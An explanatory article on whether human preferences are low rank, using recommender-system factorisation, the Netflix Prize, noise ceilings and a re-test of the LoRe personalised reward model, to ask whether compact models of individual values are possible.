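# Low-rank structure in human preferences as evidence for compact models of values

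## What low rank means in preference data

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, often describe each customer by a short list of numbers inferred from past ratings, and use it to predict how the customer will rate other things. Some developers of AI assistants now model people's preferences between an assistant's answers the same way. When this works well, the record of who likes what has low rank, meaning that a few numbers per person and a few per item reproduce it closely.

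An assistant that serves one person has to predict some of that person's preferences when it drafts a will or compares two treatments, because it can't ask about all of them. A few dozen observed choices would leave most of the person's preferences unknown if people differ in thousands of independent ways, but might be enough if people differ in only five. In that case, the assistant could work from a compact value model, which is a description of one person's values short enough to learn from a modest number of choices. Low rank in existing data is some evidence that such models are possible, though how much depends on what is in the data and how one counts the dimensions.

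### The table and its factors

Preference data can form a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. An item can be a film, a policy, a medical treatment or an assistant's reply to a particular prompt. Each cell holds the score that one person gives one item. In practice, most cells are empty because nobody rates everything.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, a method for personalising language models, write the table as a product of two smaller ones:

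$$P = WR$$

With $N$ people, $M$ items and rank $B$, the table $W$ has $N$ rows, each containing one person's $B$ user weights. These weights place the person on $B$ latent dimensions (axes inferred from the data rather than measured directly). The table $R$ is the shared basis, which has $B$ scores for each of the $M$ items and is the same for everyone. A person's score for an item is the sum of their weights, each multiplied by the item's matching score. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the same calculation for film ratings.

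A table of 1,000 people and 500 items has 500,000 cells, but a rank-5 factorisation of it needs only 5,000 user weights and 2,500 item scores. Bose and colleagues keep the basis fixed for new people and fit only their weights, so in this example each new person would add five numbers. Language models have too many possible prompts and replies to list as columns, so the basis becomes a set of functions that compute scores from the text. The result is a personalised reward model, which scores an AI system's responses by a given person's predicted preference for them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also uses this form and calls it a "compact representation of user-specific preferences".

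A toy example has four options, one latent dimension and three people. The common scores are the average person's scores for the options. The loadings are how much each option's score changes when a person's position on the dimension rises by one.

| | Position | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common scores | | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Loadings | | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ines | −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
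| Omar | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Ruth's score for C is 0 + (1 × 2) = 2, and Ines's is 0 + (−1 × 2) = −2. One number tells the three people apart. (Strictly, the table has rank two, because the common scores act as a second dimension on which everybody has the weight 1. Subtract them and a table of rank one remains.)

But that one number can't predict a person's preferences without the common scores. A program with only the loadings and positions would predict that Omar is indifferent between all four options, when he puts A three points above C. Recommender systems therefore estimate averages separately from the factors. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and a critical viewer called Joe gives 0.3 less than average, so the estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9 stars before adding any latent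 factors.

The common scores can also depend on any number of considerations. If a hundred go into them and people disagree about how to weigh only one, the table looks just like the one above. So low rank describes how people differ, and it doesn't imply that any one person's values are simple. It also applies only to a particular set of items, and a different set might reveal other differences.

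### From scores to choices

People seldom report scores on a common scale. More often they pick one of two options, and the Bradley–Terry model links the picks to the scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. If a person's scores for options $i$ and $j$ are $s_i$ and $s_j$, the probability of picking $i$ is

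$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

When two options have equal scores, a person picks each one 50% of the time. They pick an option with a one-point lead 73% of the time, a two-point lead 88% and a four-point lead 98%. Ines therefore picks C over B about 2% of the time, Omar 27% and Ruth 88%, so a single number per person is enough to reverse a choice.

Choices depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score in Ruth's row would leave her choices the same, so they can't reveal how much she likes the whole set. Some pairs are also much more informative than others. One step along the dimension changes the gap between B and C by three points but the gap between A and D by only one, so an assistant placing a newcomer learns more from asking about B and C. Even then, one answer is weak evidence. Omar picks C over B about one time in four, and a program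 given only that pick would place him closer to Ruth than he is.

The model assumes that each person's preferences fit on a single scale, so it fails for cyclic preferences, where someone tends to pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Fang and colleagues describe this loss by counting free parameters. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities for $n$ options, and the model describes them all with $n-1$ numbers. For four options, that is three numbers for six probabilities. The model therefore compresses each person's preferences before anyone asks how many dimensions separate one person from another.

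### Four sources of variation

Real answers are messier than the toy table. It helps to write the score that person $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as a sum of four parts:

$$s_{ijt} = m_j + \sum_{k} w_{ik} v_{jk} + u_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

The first term, $m_j$, is the component people share. The sum is over the latent dimensions, with user weights $w$ and loadings $v$. The term $u_{ij}$ is the idiosyncratic component, a person's stable preference about an item that the dimensions don't capture. The last term, $e_{ijt}$, is instability, the variation in one person's answers to a repeated question.

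The last three parts come from political science. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) used a survey in which 1,137 Americans answered 13 policy questions and 513 of them answered the same questions again some weeks later. Averaged over the questions, one ideological dimension accounted for about 1/7 of the variation between people, idiosyncratic preference for 3/7 and instability for 3/7. The analysis covers only differences between respondents, so these shares leave out whatever they agreed on.

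Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, measured the shared component. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among the women they told to follow their own taste, agreement about which items were better made up 45% of the variance for faces and 16% for artworks. Private taste, meaning a person's particular reactions to particular items, made up 26% for faces and 47% for artworks. Error made up 18% and 23%, and most of the remainder came from some women giving higher ratings overall. The balance between shared and private taste can therefore differ greatly between kinds of item, even with the same raters and the same scale. Private taste in this sense includes both the latent dimensions and the idiosyncratic component, and separating them requires a factorisation.

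Both teams needed repeated answers because, when the dimensions don't predict someone's answer, asking once can't show whether it reflects a firm personal view or a passing whim. When Lauderdale and colleagues used only the first round of their survey, they attributed nearly the same share of the variation to ideology but could no longer tell idiosyncrasy from instability. If the leftover variation is instability, a few numbers already capture everything an assistant could learn about the person. But if it is idiosyncratic preference, an assistant relying on those numbers will be wrong about the same matters every time, and the person may care about them. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a 2025 book based on repeated surveys in Britain, argues that idiosyncratic opinion is widespread and affects how people vote.

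Even with two rounds, Lauderdale and colleagues couldn't separate instability from real changes of mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem among people who rate AI answers in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently answer a different question from the one the researchers intended. This looks like a stable individual preference, but part of it is a difference in how raters read the instructions.

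### The noise ceiling

If someone answers the same question differently on different days, no model can match every answer. The best accuracy any model can reach given this variation is called the noise ceiling. Researchers usually estimate it by asking people the same questions again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI answers and later repeated some of the comparisons. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

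If the two sessions are independent, 68% agreement between them implies a ceiling on a model's accuracy somewhere between 68% and 80%. The ceiling is 80% if the person favours one answer in each pair and picks it 80% of the time. Two picks then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always predicts the favoured answer is right 80% of the time. If the person instead always picks the same answer in some pairs and chooses at random in the rest, the ceiling is 68%. The 68% agreement also has a standard error of about five points, because it comes from only 75 comparisons.

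A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has a lower accuracy ceiling than a personal model, because it is limited by disagreement between people as well as by each person's own inconsistency. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) estimates this lower ceiling by checking how well a group's average judgment matches each member's own. Including the member in the average gives an upper bound, and leaving the member out gives a lower one. The difference between the ceilings for the two kinds of model is the most that personalisation can add to accuracy.

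*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives figures that let us estimate how much a model can gain by predicting individual differences. The study used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with 1,052 people. Random guessing was right 35% of the time, and naming the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. No model that gives everybody the same answer can beat 59.3% on these data. People's own answers two weeks later matched their first ones 79.5% of the time. A language model given each person's interview and survey answers reached 72.8%, and one that the researchers also trained on other people's answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. That second model covered 15.9 of the 20.2 points between the common answer and the retest, or nearly four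 fifths. Individual differences here are clearly predictable, but the models needed a lot of information to predict them, including an interview of about two hours, so the result doesn't show that a few numbers would be enough.

### Counting dimensions

A common way to count dimensions is to add them one at a time and see how much of the variance in the table each explains. This method isn't reliable on its own. *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (Owen and Perry, 2009) explains that a higher rank always fits the observed table better, and full rank reproduces it exactly, including the noise. Three dimensions will reproduce any table with three rows, even one full of random digits. Looking for the point where the gains level off isn't reliable either, because the gains shrink with each added dimension even when no dimension is more real than any other.

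The alternative is to hide some cells, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. In the toy table with the common scores subtracted, we can hide Ruth's entry for C. Ines's entries are −1 for A and −2 for C, so in a one-dimensional model each person's entry for C is twice their entry for A. Ruth's entry for A is 1, so the model predicts 2 for C, which is correct. Owen and Perry do this with whole blocks of rows and columns and choose the rank that gives the smallest error. Extra dimensions that only fit noise make the predictions worse, so the error stops falling once the model includes the useful dimensions. For choices, the equivalent measure is held-out accuracy, which is how often a model correctly predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

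Owen and Perry also give a case where the method misses something real. A table with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else has rank one, but nobody could predict the 1 from the zeros, so rank one and rank zero get the same held-out prediction score. An idiosyncratic preference is much like that 1, because it is real but can't be predicted from the rest of the table. A real dimension can also fail to improve predictions when each person has answered too few questions to be placed on it. So a held-out test finds the dimensions that the data can support, and there may be more. On the other hand, many kinds of large table look approximately low rank for purely mathematical reasons, whatever the people in them are like.

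High held-out accuracy may come entirely from the component people share, so it isn't enough to show that a model has captured individual differences. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each person's weights into a population term and a personal deviation, set every deviation to zero and measure how much accuracy the model loses. The loss shows how much of the accuracy depends on knowing the individual.

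A model's predictions can support a particular number of dimensions without supporting a particular set of axes. Suppose each item has two scores, $a$ and $b$, and a person gives them weights of 3 and 1, so the total is $3a + b$. We could instead score items on the sum $a + b$ and the difference $a - b$, with weights of 2 and 1. The total is then $2(a + b) + (a - b)$, which is also $3a + b$. Eldagla and colleagues prove for their model that any invertible change of axes, with the matching change in the weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. A researcher can therefore choose the axes so that one of them matches a concept such as confidence as well or as badly as they like. Naming an axis "confidence" requires a reason from outside the factorisation.

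### Two hypotheses about values

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, state the optimistic assumption that in many everyday domains, a fairly small set of factors drives most of people's preferences. How far this extends is an open question. One hypothesis is that preferences are also compressible in moral, political, medical and financial choices, where values matter most and mistakes do the most harm. Another is that compressibility is mainly a feature of consumer tastes, and that people's views on weightier matters depend too much on the particular case for a few numbers to capture them.

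Before looking at any data, both low and high rank are plausible. If people hold general values such as honesty or loyalty, those values should tie many separate judgments together, and a few weights might account for many of them. But the same value can count differently in different cases, and a person can hold a firm view on one issue that doesn't follow from anything else they believe.

If the first hypothesis is right, a few user weights should raise held-out accuracy on value-laden choices well above what the shared component achieves alone, and close to the noise ceiling. If the second is right, accuracy should level off well below the ceiling on questions that people answer the same way each time. The ceiling needs to be checked because moral answers are less stable than one might think. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the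 same six life-and-death dilemmas about a week apart. Ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.66, and 14% of them moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other.

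## Film ratings and the Netflix Prize

The best-known evidence for low rank in people's tastes comes from the Netflix Prize. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix released a table of its customers' ratings and offered a million dollars for predictions 10% more accurate than those of its own system. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012), the table has 480,189 customers, 17,770 films and 100,480,507 ratings of one to five stars, so almost 99% of its cells are empty. The average customer rated 209 films, but five customers rated more than 10,000 each and many rated fewer than five.

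For the test, Netflix set aside the last nine films that each customer had rated, or fewer for customers with a short record. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explains that Netflix split these ratings into three random parts. Contestants got one part to check their models on. Netflix kept the other two secret, publishing scores on one (the quiz set) and awarding the prize on the other (the test set). The score was the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

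$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2}$$

Here $r_{ui}$ is the rating that customer $u$ gave film $i$, $\hat r_{ui}$ is the prediction and $n$ is the number of hidden ratings. A model that is one star off every time has an RMSE of 1, and so does a model that is right on three films out of four and two stars off on the fourth.

Netflix's own system scored 0.9514 on the quiz set, so the prize threshold there was 0.8563. The winning team reached 0.8554 in July 2009. A rival team's entry tied with the winner on the test set to four decimal places but lost because it was submitted twenty minutes later.

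### Averages first

Much of the accuracy comes from simple averages rather than anyone's particular tastes. Feuerverger and colleagues report that predicting the overall average for every rating gives an error of 1.1296 on the ratings that contestants could check. Predicting each film's average lowers the error to 1.0528, and fitting film and customer averages together lowers it to 0.9841.

Koren improved on this by letting the averages change over time. A film's average could differ from one ten-week period to the next. A customer's average could drift over the years and jump on a single day, because the customer was in a good mood or someone else in the household was rating. With an adjustment for how much of the scale each customer uses, these averages reach 0.9555 on the quiz set, almost as good as Netflix's system.

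Adjusting also for the number of films that a customer had rated on the same day brought the error down to 0.9278, well below Netflix's. Koren's explanation is that people who rate many films at once do it from memory, and those who disliked a popular film have often forgotten it. If so, the adjustment reflects which films people choose to rate and has little to do with how much they would like a given film.

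Koren points out that averages can't produce personal recommendations, however accurate they are. *Less Can Be More* (2023) notes that some people give five stars to anything they enjoy, while others give three. Accounting for this improves the predicted ratings, but it moves all of a customer's predictions up or down together, so every customer still has the same predicted favourite film.

### Adding the factors

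Matrix factorisation adds the customer's weighted factor scores to these averages:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i \cdot p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_i$ and $b_u$ are the film's and the customer's deviations from it, $p_u$ holds the customer's weights, and $q_i$ holds the film's scores.

A common method for finding these numbers starts with small random values and adjusts them after each known rating. Suppose the model predicts three stars and the customer gave five, so the error is 2. On one factor, the film's score is 0.5 and the customer's weight is 0.2. With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.01 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the film's score goes up by 0.01 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.004. The next prediction for this pair will be slightly higher. Koren's programs typically made about 40 passes through the data.

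Left alone, this procedure would fit noise, above all for customers with few ratings. Koren and colleagues therefore minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large values, which is called regularisation:

$$\sum_{(u,i)} (r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2 + \lambda\left(\|q_i\|^2 + \|p_u\|^2 + b_i^2 + b_u^2\right)$$

Koren's formula for film averages shows the effect most simply. It adds up how far each rating is from the average and divides by the number of ratings plus 25. If a film has five ratings, all one star above average, its estimated advantage is 5/(25 + 5), or 0.17 stars. With a thousand such ratings, it would be 0.98. User weights behave similarly. If a customer has rated few films, their weights stay close to zero on every factor, so the model falls back on the averages.

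The user weights can also change over time. Koren and colleagues give the example of a fan of psychological thrillers who becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later. They keep the films' scores fixed, since the films don't change.

Some of the resulting factors are easy to recognise. In one factorisation by Koren and colleagues, the first factor runs from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads, and the second from mainstream hits to quirky independent films. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* have similar scores on both factors, so separating them takes a third.

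### How many factors the data support

The table shows how the error falls. The first two rows give errors on the ratings contestants could check, and the rest give errors on the quiz set. Netflix designed the two sets to be statistically alike.

| Model | RMSE |
| --- | --- |
| Overall average | 1.1296 |
| Film and customer averages | 0.9841 |
| Averages that change over time | 0.9555 |
| The same averages with 20 factors | 0.8914 |
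| The same averages with 200 factors | 0.8814 |
| The same averages with 500 factors | 0.8815 |
| Koren's best factor model, 200 factors | 0.8777 |
| Koren's best factor model, 2,000 factors | 0.8762 |
| Winning combination of models | 0.8554 |

Squared errors are easier to compare because they add up like variances. The changing averages leave a squared error of 0.913. Twenty factors reduce it to 0.795 and 200 factors to 0.777, so the first 20 account for 87% of the reduction from 200. Koren's best model improved only very slightly between 200 and 2,000 factors. Koren and colleagues also found that more factors improved accuracy in every type of model they compared, up to 1,500 factors.

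Even 200 factors are few compared with 17,770 films, but they require about as many weights per customer as the average customer has ratings. That is far more than an assistant could learn about a newcomer from a few dozen choices. Twenty factors are more promising, and they still provide most of the benefit.

The number of factors also understates how much these models store about each person. Koren's 20-factor model stores 40 numbers for every customer, two per factor, with one for lasting taste and one for its drift. A more elaborate version adds another number per factor for each day on which the customer rated something. Customers rated films on 40 different days on average, so with 200 factors this version stores more than 8,000 numbers per customer. These shouldn't all be counted as dimensions of taste, since Koren included the daily ones to absorb passing fluctuations and regularisation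 keeps them small.

In addition to a customer's weights, the models use the list of films the customer has rated, regardless of the scores.

The winning entry combined hundreds of models, and its squared error was 0.036 lower than that of the best factor model, twice the gain from going from 20 factors to 200. Part of this improvement probably comes from methods that look for similarities between particular films, which Feuerverger and colleagues say pick up local patterns that factor models miss. Averaging alone may explain another part, since they also found that averaging several factor models with different starting values could beat a single larger one. So the factors miss some predictable taste, but we can't tell exactly how much from the contest.

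### How much was left to predict

To know how much individual taste the factors leave out, we need the noise ceiling, which is the best accuracy possible given the noise in users' ratings. For an error measure, this is the lowest achievable error, which recommender researchers call the "magic barrier". *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) examines this noise, and *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes a user study in a commercial film-recommendation community.

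Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, applied the idea to the Netflix data. They had 67 people rate film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers mixed in to make the earlier ratings harder to remember. The rating changed at least once in 213 of the 335 person-trailer pairs. The best possible model would predict each person's average rating for each trailer, and its error would be the scatter around that average. Assuming that Netflix customers are equally inconsistent, Jasberg and Sizov estimated that the lowest achievable error on the Netflix data was about 0.669, compared with the winning entry's 0.8567 on the test set.

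An error floor of 0.669 corresponds to a squared error of 0.447. The changing averages leave a squared error of 0.913, so about 0.466 was predictable in principle. On this estimate, 200 factors capture 29% of the predictable part and the winning combination captures 39%. Even the best model would therefore miss most of the stable differences in how people rate films.

The estimate is uncertain, though, because trailers aren't films and 67 people are a small sample. Netflix accounts often covered whole households, customers rated some films long after seeing them, and Netflix altered some of the data to protect privacy. These features of the data would push the real floor up. If it were 0.75, the factors would capture 39% and the winner 52%. But the floor that Jasberg and Sizov measured for trailers, 0.733, leaves out the 122 pairs where the rating never changed. Including them would lower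 it to about 0.58.

Feuerverger and colleagues think the winning 10% improvement is close to the best anyone can do with these data, but Jasberg and Sizov think a further improvement of about 20% is possible. Both could be right, because some of the error above the noise floor may come from idiosyncratic preferences, which a longer list of user weights wouldn't capture.

### Why large tables can look low rank

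Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why Are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, argue that a good low-rank fit may reflect the properties of large tables more than those of people. This challenges the assumption, made so far in the argument, that such a fit is evidence about people. In their model, each person and each item has a list of $d$ hidden traits, where $d$ can be very large, and a function $f$ turns the two lists into a score. The two main conditions are that the traits are bounded and that $f$ is very smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order and they grow no faster than exponentially with the order.

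For $N$ people and $M$ items, the theorem says that some table of rank at most

$$r = \left\lceil 8\ln(N+M+1)\left(1+\frac{2(C_u+C_v+1)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \right\rceil$$

matches every cell to within $\varepsilon$ times the largest value of $f$. This is a stricter standard than RMSE, which allows large errors in a few cells. $C_u$ and $C_v$ are constants that depend on $f$ and the traits but not on the size of the table, so the rank grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

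The first step of the proof is to write the score as a sum of products. With one trait each and $f = e^{ab}$, for example, the score is $1 + ab + a^2b^2/2 + \dots$, and each term is a function of the person's trait times a function of the item's trait. Cutting the sum off after enough terms gives an accurate factorisation, but it may have an enormous number of factors. The second step reduces that number using the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which any set of points in a high-dimensional space can be mapped into far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. The number of dimensions needed depends on the number of points and the precision, not on the original number of dimensions. The same mapping also nearly preserves the sums of products that give the scores.

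*When big data actually are low-rank* (Budzinskiy, 2024) shows that Udell and Townsend go too far in concluding that the rank grows slowly "no matter how many genres or topics generate the data". Their proof is correct, but its constants depend on the number of traits, $d$, and exceed $d^d$, which is ten billion for ten traits. The rank is independent of the number of traits only for narrower families of functions, such as those that depend only on the distance between the person's and the item's traits, or only on their inner product (the sum of the products of matching traits).

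Factor models use the inner product, so the result applies to them, but the ranks it guarantees are large. For scores between −1 and 1 and errors of at most 0.1, Budzinskiy gets a rank of 21,713 for a table with 100,000 rows and columns. The same formula gives about 21,600 for the Netflix table, which is more than the number of films, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore can't explain why 20 factors do so well on film ratings, which remains a finding about the films and the people who rated them.

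Even so, a low approximate rank doesn't show that people have few latent dimensions. In one experiment, Udell and Townsend gave every row and column of a table a random position on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions and set each score to $e^{-D^2}$, where $D$ is the distance between the two positions. At the looser tolerances they tried, up to 0.03, the rank grew only slowly with the size of the table. Random positions on such a sphere are nearly always almost the same distance apart, so nearly every score is within 0.03 of 0.135. A table with 0.135 in every cell has rank one and matches nearly every score to within that tolerance, even though the rows' positions vary in 1,000 dimensions.

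A large shared component and a lot of noise could obscure dimensions in real ratings in the same way. A factor model may also need several factors to describe a single trait. For example, each viewer might like a certain amount of violence in a film and lose interest when there is much more or much less.

The number of underlying traits may not matter for prediction alone, since 20 weights that predict someone's ratings well enough are useful whatever produced the ratings. The number matters more when a small difference in score decides a choice, or when the person faces options unlike those in the table, where differences that were negligible before may become large.

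### What a few factors lose

Factors are chosen to reduce the total error, which works against unusual tastes. Suppose everyone differs from the average by half a star on one dimension, in either direction. A factor for that dimension removes 0.25 from the mean squared error. If 1% of viewers differ by two stars on another dimension and the rest don't differ at all, a factor for that one removes only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. A model limited to one factor will therefore capture the mild difference that everybody has rather than the strong one that matters to a few.

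A model with few factors is also limited in how it can rank films. With two factors, each pair of films defines a line across the plane of possible user weights, separating customers who prefer one film from those who prefer the other. Ten films give 45 lines, which cut the plane into at most 916 regions, one for each ranking the model can produce. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten films, so the model will misrank them for any viewer whose true ranking isn't among the 916, however much data it has. A model with twenty factors can produce any ranking of 21 films, but only a tiny fraction of the possible rankings of a thousand.

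Rarely watched films fare even worse. In the Netflix data, the 1,000 most-rated films have 62.5% of the ratings, and the other 16,770 share the rest. Errors on an obscure film therefore hardly affect the score, and because the film has few ratings, regularisation pulls its predicted ratings towards the average. Testing on each customer's last nine ratings gives light users more weight in the score, but it does not do the same for obscure films.

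The ratings are also a selected sample, because people mostly rate films they chose to watch. Feuerverger and colleagues stress that ratings aren't missing at random, and that using this fact was critical in the contest. Two customers who avoid horror films for different reasons may look identical in the table, since neither has rated any. The held-out ratings come from the same kind of choices, so they can't reveal the difference either. The difference would matter to an assistant as soon as it had to judge an option the person would never have picked unprompted.

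## The LoRe reward model and its re-test

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, takes the kind of factor model used for films and applies it to an AI assistant's answers. Bose and colleagues released it in April 2025 and presented it at a machine-learning workshop that year. They reported that, with fewer than four examples from each new person, LoRe predicted that person's choices between AI answers far better than a shared model did. This looked like strong evidence for compact value models, but a re-test in November 2026 found no benefit from personal weights and a serious fault in LoRe's released code.

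### How LoRe scores an answer

LoRe builds on an existing reward model, which stays frozen, meaning that its own numbers never change. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the frozen model produces an embedding $e(x,y)$, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A table $A$ with $B$ rows and 4,096 columns turns the embedding into $B$ basis rewards, and person $i$'s weights combine these into a score:

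$$s_i(x,y) = w_i^\top A\,e(x,y), \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1$$

The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that the person picks one answer over another. Bose and colleagues first fit $A$ together with the weights of one group of people. They chose $B$, between 2 and 50, by checking accuracy on separate data. For a new person, they fit only that person's $B$ weights.

Since the weights are never negative and sum to one, each person's scores are a weighted average of the basis rewards. The toy table from earlier fits this form with $B = 2$ if Ines's and Ruth's rows are the basis rewards. Ines has weights of 1 and 0, Ruth has 0 and 1, and Omar has ½ and ½, because his scores of 3, 1, 0 and 2 are halfway between theirs. So two basis rewards allow people to differ along one dimension, and $B$ basis rewards allow $B - 1$. With only one, everybody has the weight 1 and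 the same scores. In their code, Bose and colleagues use this one-basis case as the shared model they compare LoRe with.

Averaging also means that LoRe can fit everyone only if its basis rewards are at least as extreme as the most extreme people. A person one step beyond Ruth, for example, would need weights of −½ and 1½, which LoRe doesn't allow.

### Three tests

The first dataset, PersonalLLM, has synthetic users. Each prompt comes with answers from eight language models, and ten existing reward models have scored every answer. Bose and colleagues created 2,000 users by giving each a random mix of the ten reward models. They fitted the basis to half of these users, with 45 choices each, and treated the rest as new users with nine choices each. When nearly every user followed just one of the ten reward models, LoRe predicted 93.8% of held-out choices and the shared model 86.4%.

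This result provides no evidence about people. Each synthetic user's scores are a weighted average of ten columns, so the table has rank ten at most by construction, and the weights meet LoRe's own constraints. The synthetic users' choices are also perfectly consistent. The test does show that LoRe can find low-rank structure when it exists. It also shows how well a shared model can do when users supposedly differ a lot. Each choice was between a user's highest- and lowest-scored answers, and the ten reward models often agree about those.

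The annotators in Reddit TLDR are real people, but there are only 40 of them. They compared summaries of Reddit posts. Bose and colleagues fitted the basis to 20 annotators and treated the other 20 as new, with 50 choices each. With 100 training choices from each of the first 20, LoRe reached 65.6% and the shared model 60.0%. With 150, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%, so LoRe's lead halved from 5.6 points to 2.8. If the lead came from individual preferences, more data should preserve or widen it. Part of the first lead may have arisen because the shared model hadn't had enough training.

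The most striking result came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between AI models and people around the world. Bose and colleagues fitted the basis to 643 participants and treated another 643 as new. LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy and the shared model 62.5%, although the first group averaged only 3.84 examples per person and the second 3.87.

There were reasons to be wary of this figure. LoRe's lead was larger here, with four choices from each new user, than on Reddit TLDR, with 50. Four choices between two answers have only 16 possible outcomes, so they can sort people into at most 16 groups, and fewer if people are inconsistent. A model could gain 8.5 points from so little information only if people differed in a few very clear ways. LoRe also needs few numbers per person but many for the basis that everyone shares. Each basis reward contains 4,096 numbers, and the first group supplied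 only about 2,470 examples in total from which to learn them.

### How PRISM was collected

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website for paid studies, in November and December 2023. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they would like AI to behave. They then had up to six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in their community or country.

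The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four of 21 language models replied, each instructed to use 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant rated two of its replies at each later turn. To train a reward model, researchers turn these ratings into pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply.

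PRISM is much closer than film ratings to the choices where a person's values matter, since its common topics include abortion, religion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people hardly ever rated the same reply, and a table of people and replies is almost empty. A factor model can compare two participants only if the embeddings capture a similarity that both care about, such as one between a reply to the first about abortion and a reply to the second about immigration. The later turns are also hard to learn from because both replies come from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that such replies are more alike than replies from different models and get closer scores, so many of these choices must be near-ties.

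The data still show plenty of disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven non-religious participants, and people still preferred different replies. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it was one of the options. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, which Kirk and colleagues say the rating scale increases.

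Much of PRISM may be a poor test of personalisation, though, because one reply in a pair is simply better. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) filters the data down to only 723 participants. It keeps people with at least five pairs, prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed.

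### Separating the population from the person

For the re-test, Eldagla and colleagues used Reward Basis Decomposition, which keeps LoRe's frozen embeddings and shared basis but splits each person's weights into a population term $\bar w$ and a personal deviation $\delta_i$:

$$s_i(x,y) = (\bar w + \delta_i)^\top A\,e(x,y)$$

The weights can be negative, so a single basis reward can describe two people with opposite tastes, where LoRe needs two. The fit also puts separate penalties on large population terms and large personal terms. When the data contain little information about a person, the model falls back on the population's scores, much as Koren's film model does with averages.

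Their main test used Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between AI answers from 15,000 people in five countries. They took 200 English-language users with a median of 225 pairs each, used embeddings from the same family of reward models as LoRe, and fitted models with 1 to 20 basis rewards. The full model was right on about 67% of held-out pairs, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model. Removing all the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the whole improvement came from the shared component.

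Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their penalty had suppressed real differences. They varied its strength and removed it, but the personal terms still didn't help. The terms also didn't help among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

They also tested predictions for new users, which an assistant would have to make. They fitted the basis and population term to 140 people, then learned a personal term for each of 60 new users from a few of their choices. The pretrained reward model was right on 63.8% of the new users' held-out pairs.

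| Choices from each new user | Population term only | With a fitted personal term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Learning about the individual never improved predictions. With five or ten choices from each person, it seems to have made them slightly worse, because the personal term fitted noise. On PRISM, weights fitted to one participant predicted that participant's choices no better than weights fitted to another participant chosen at random.

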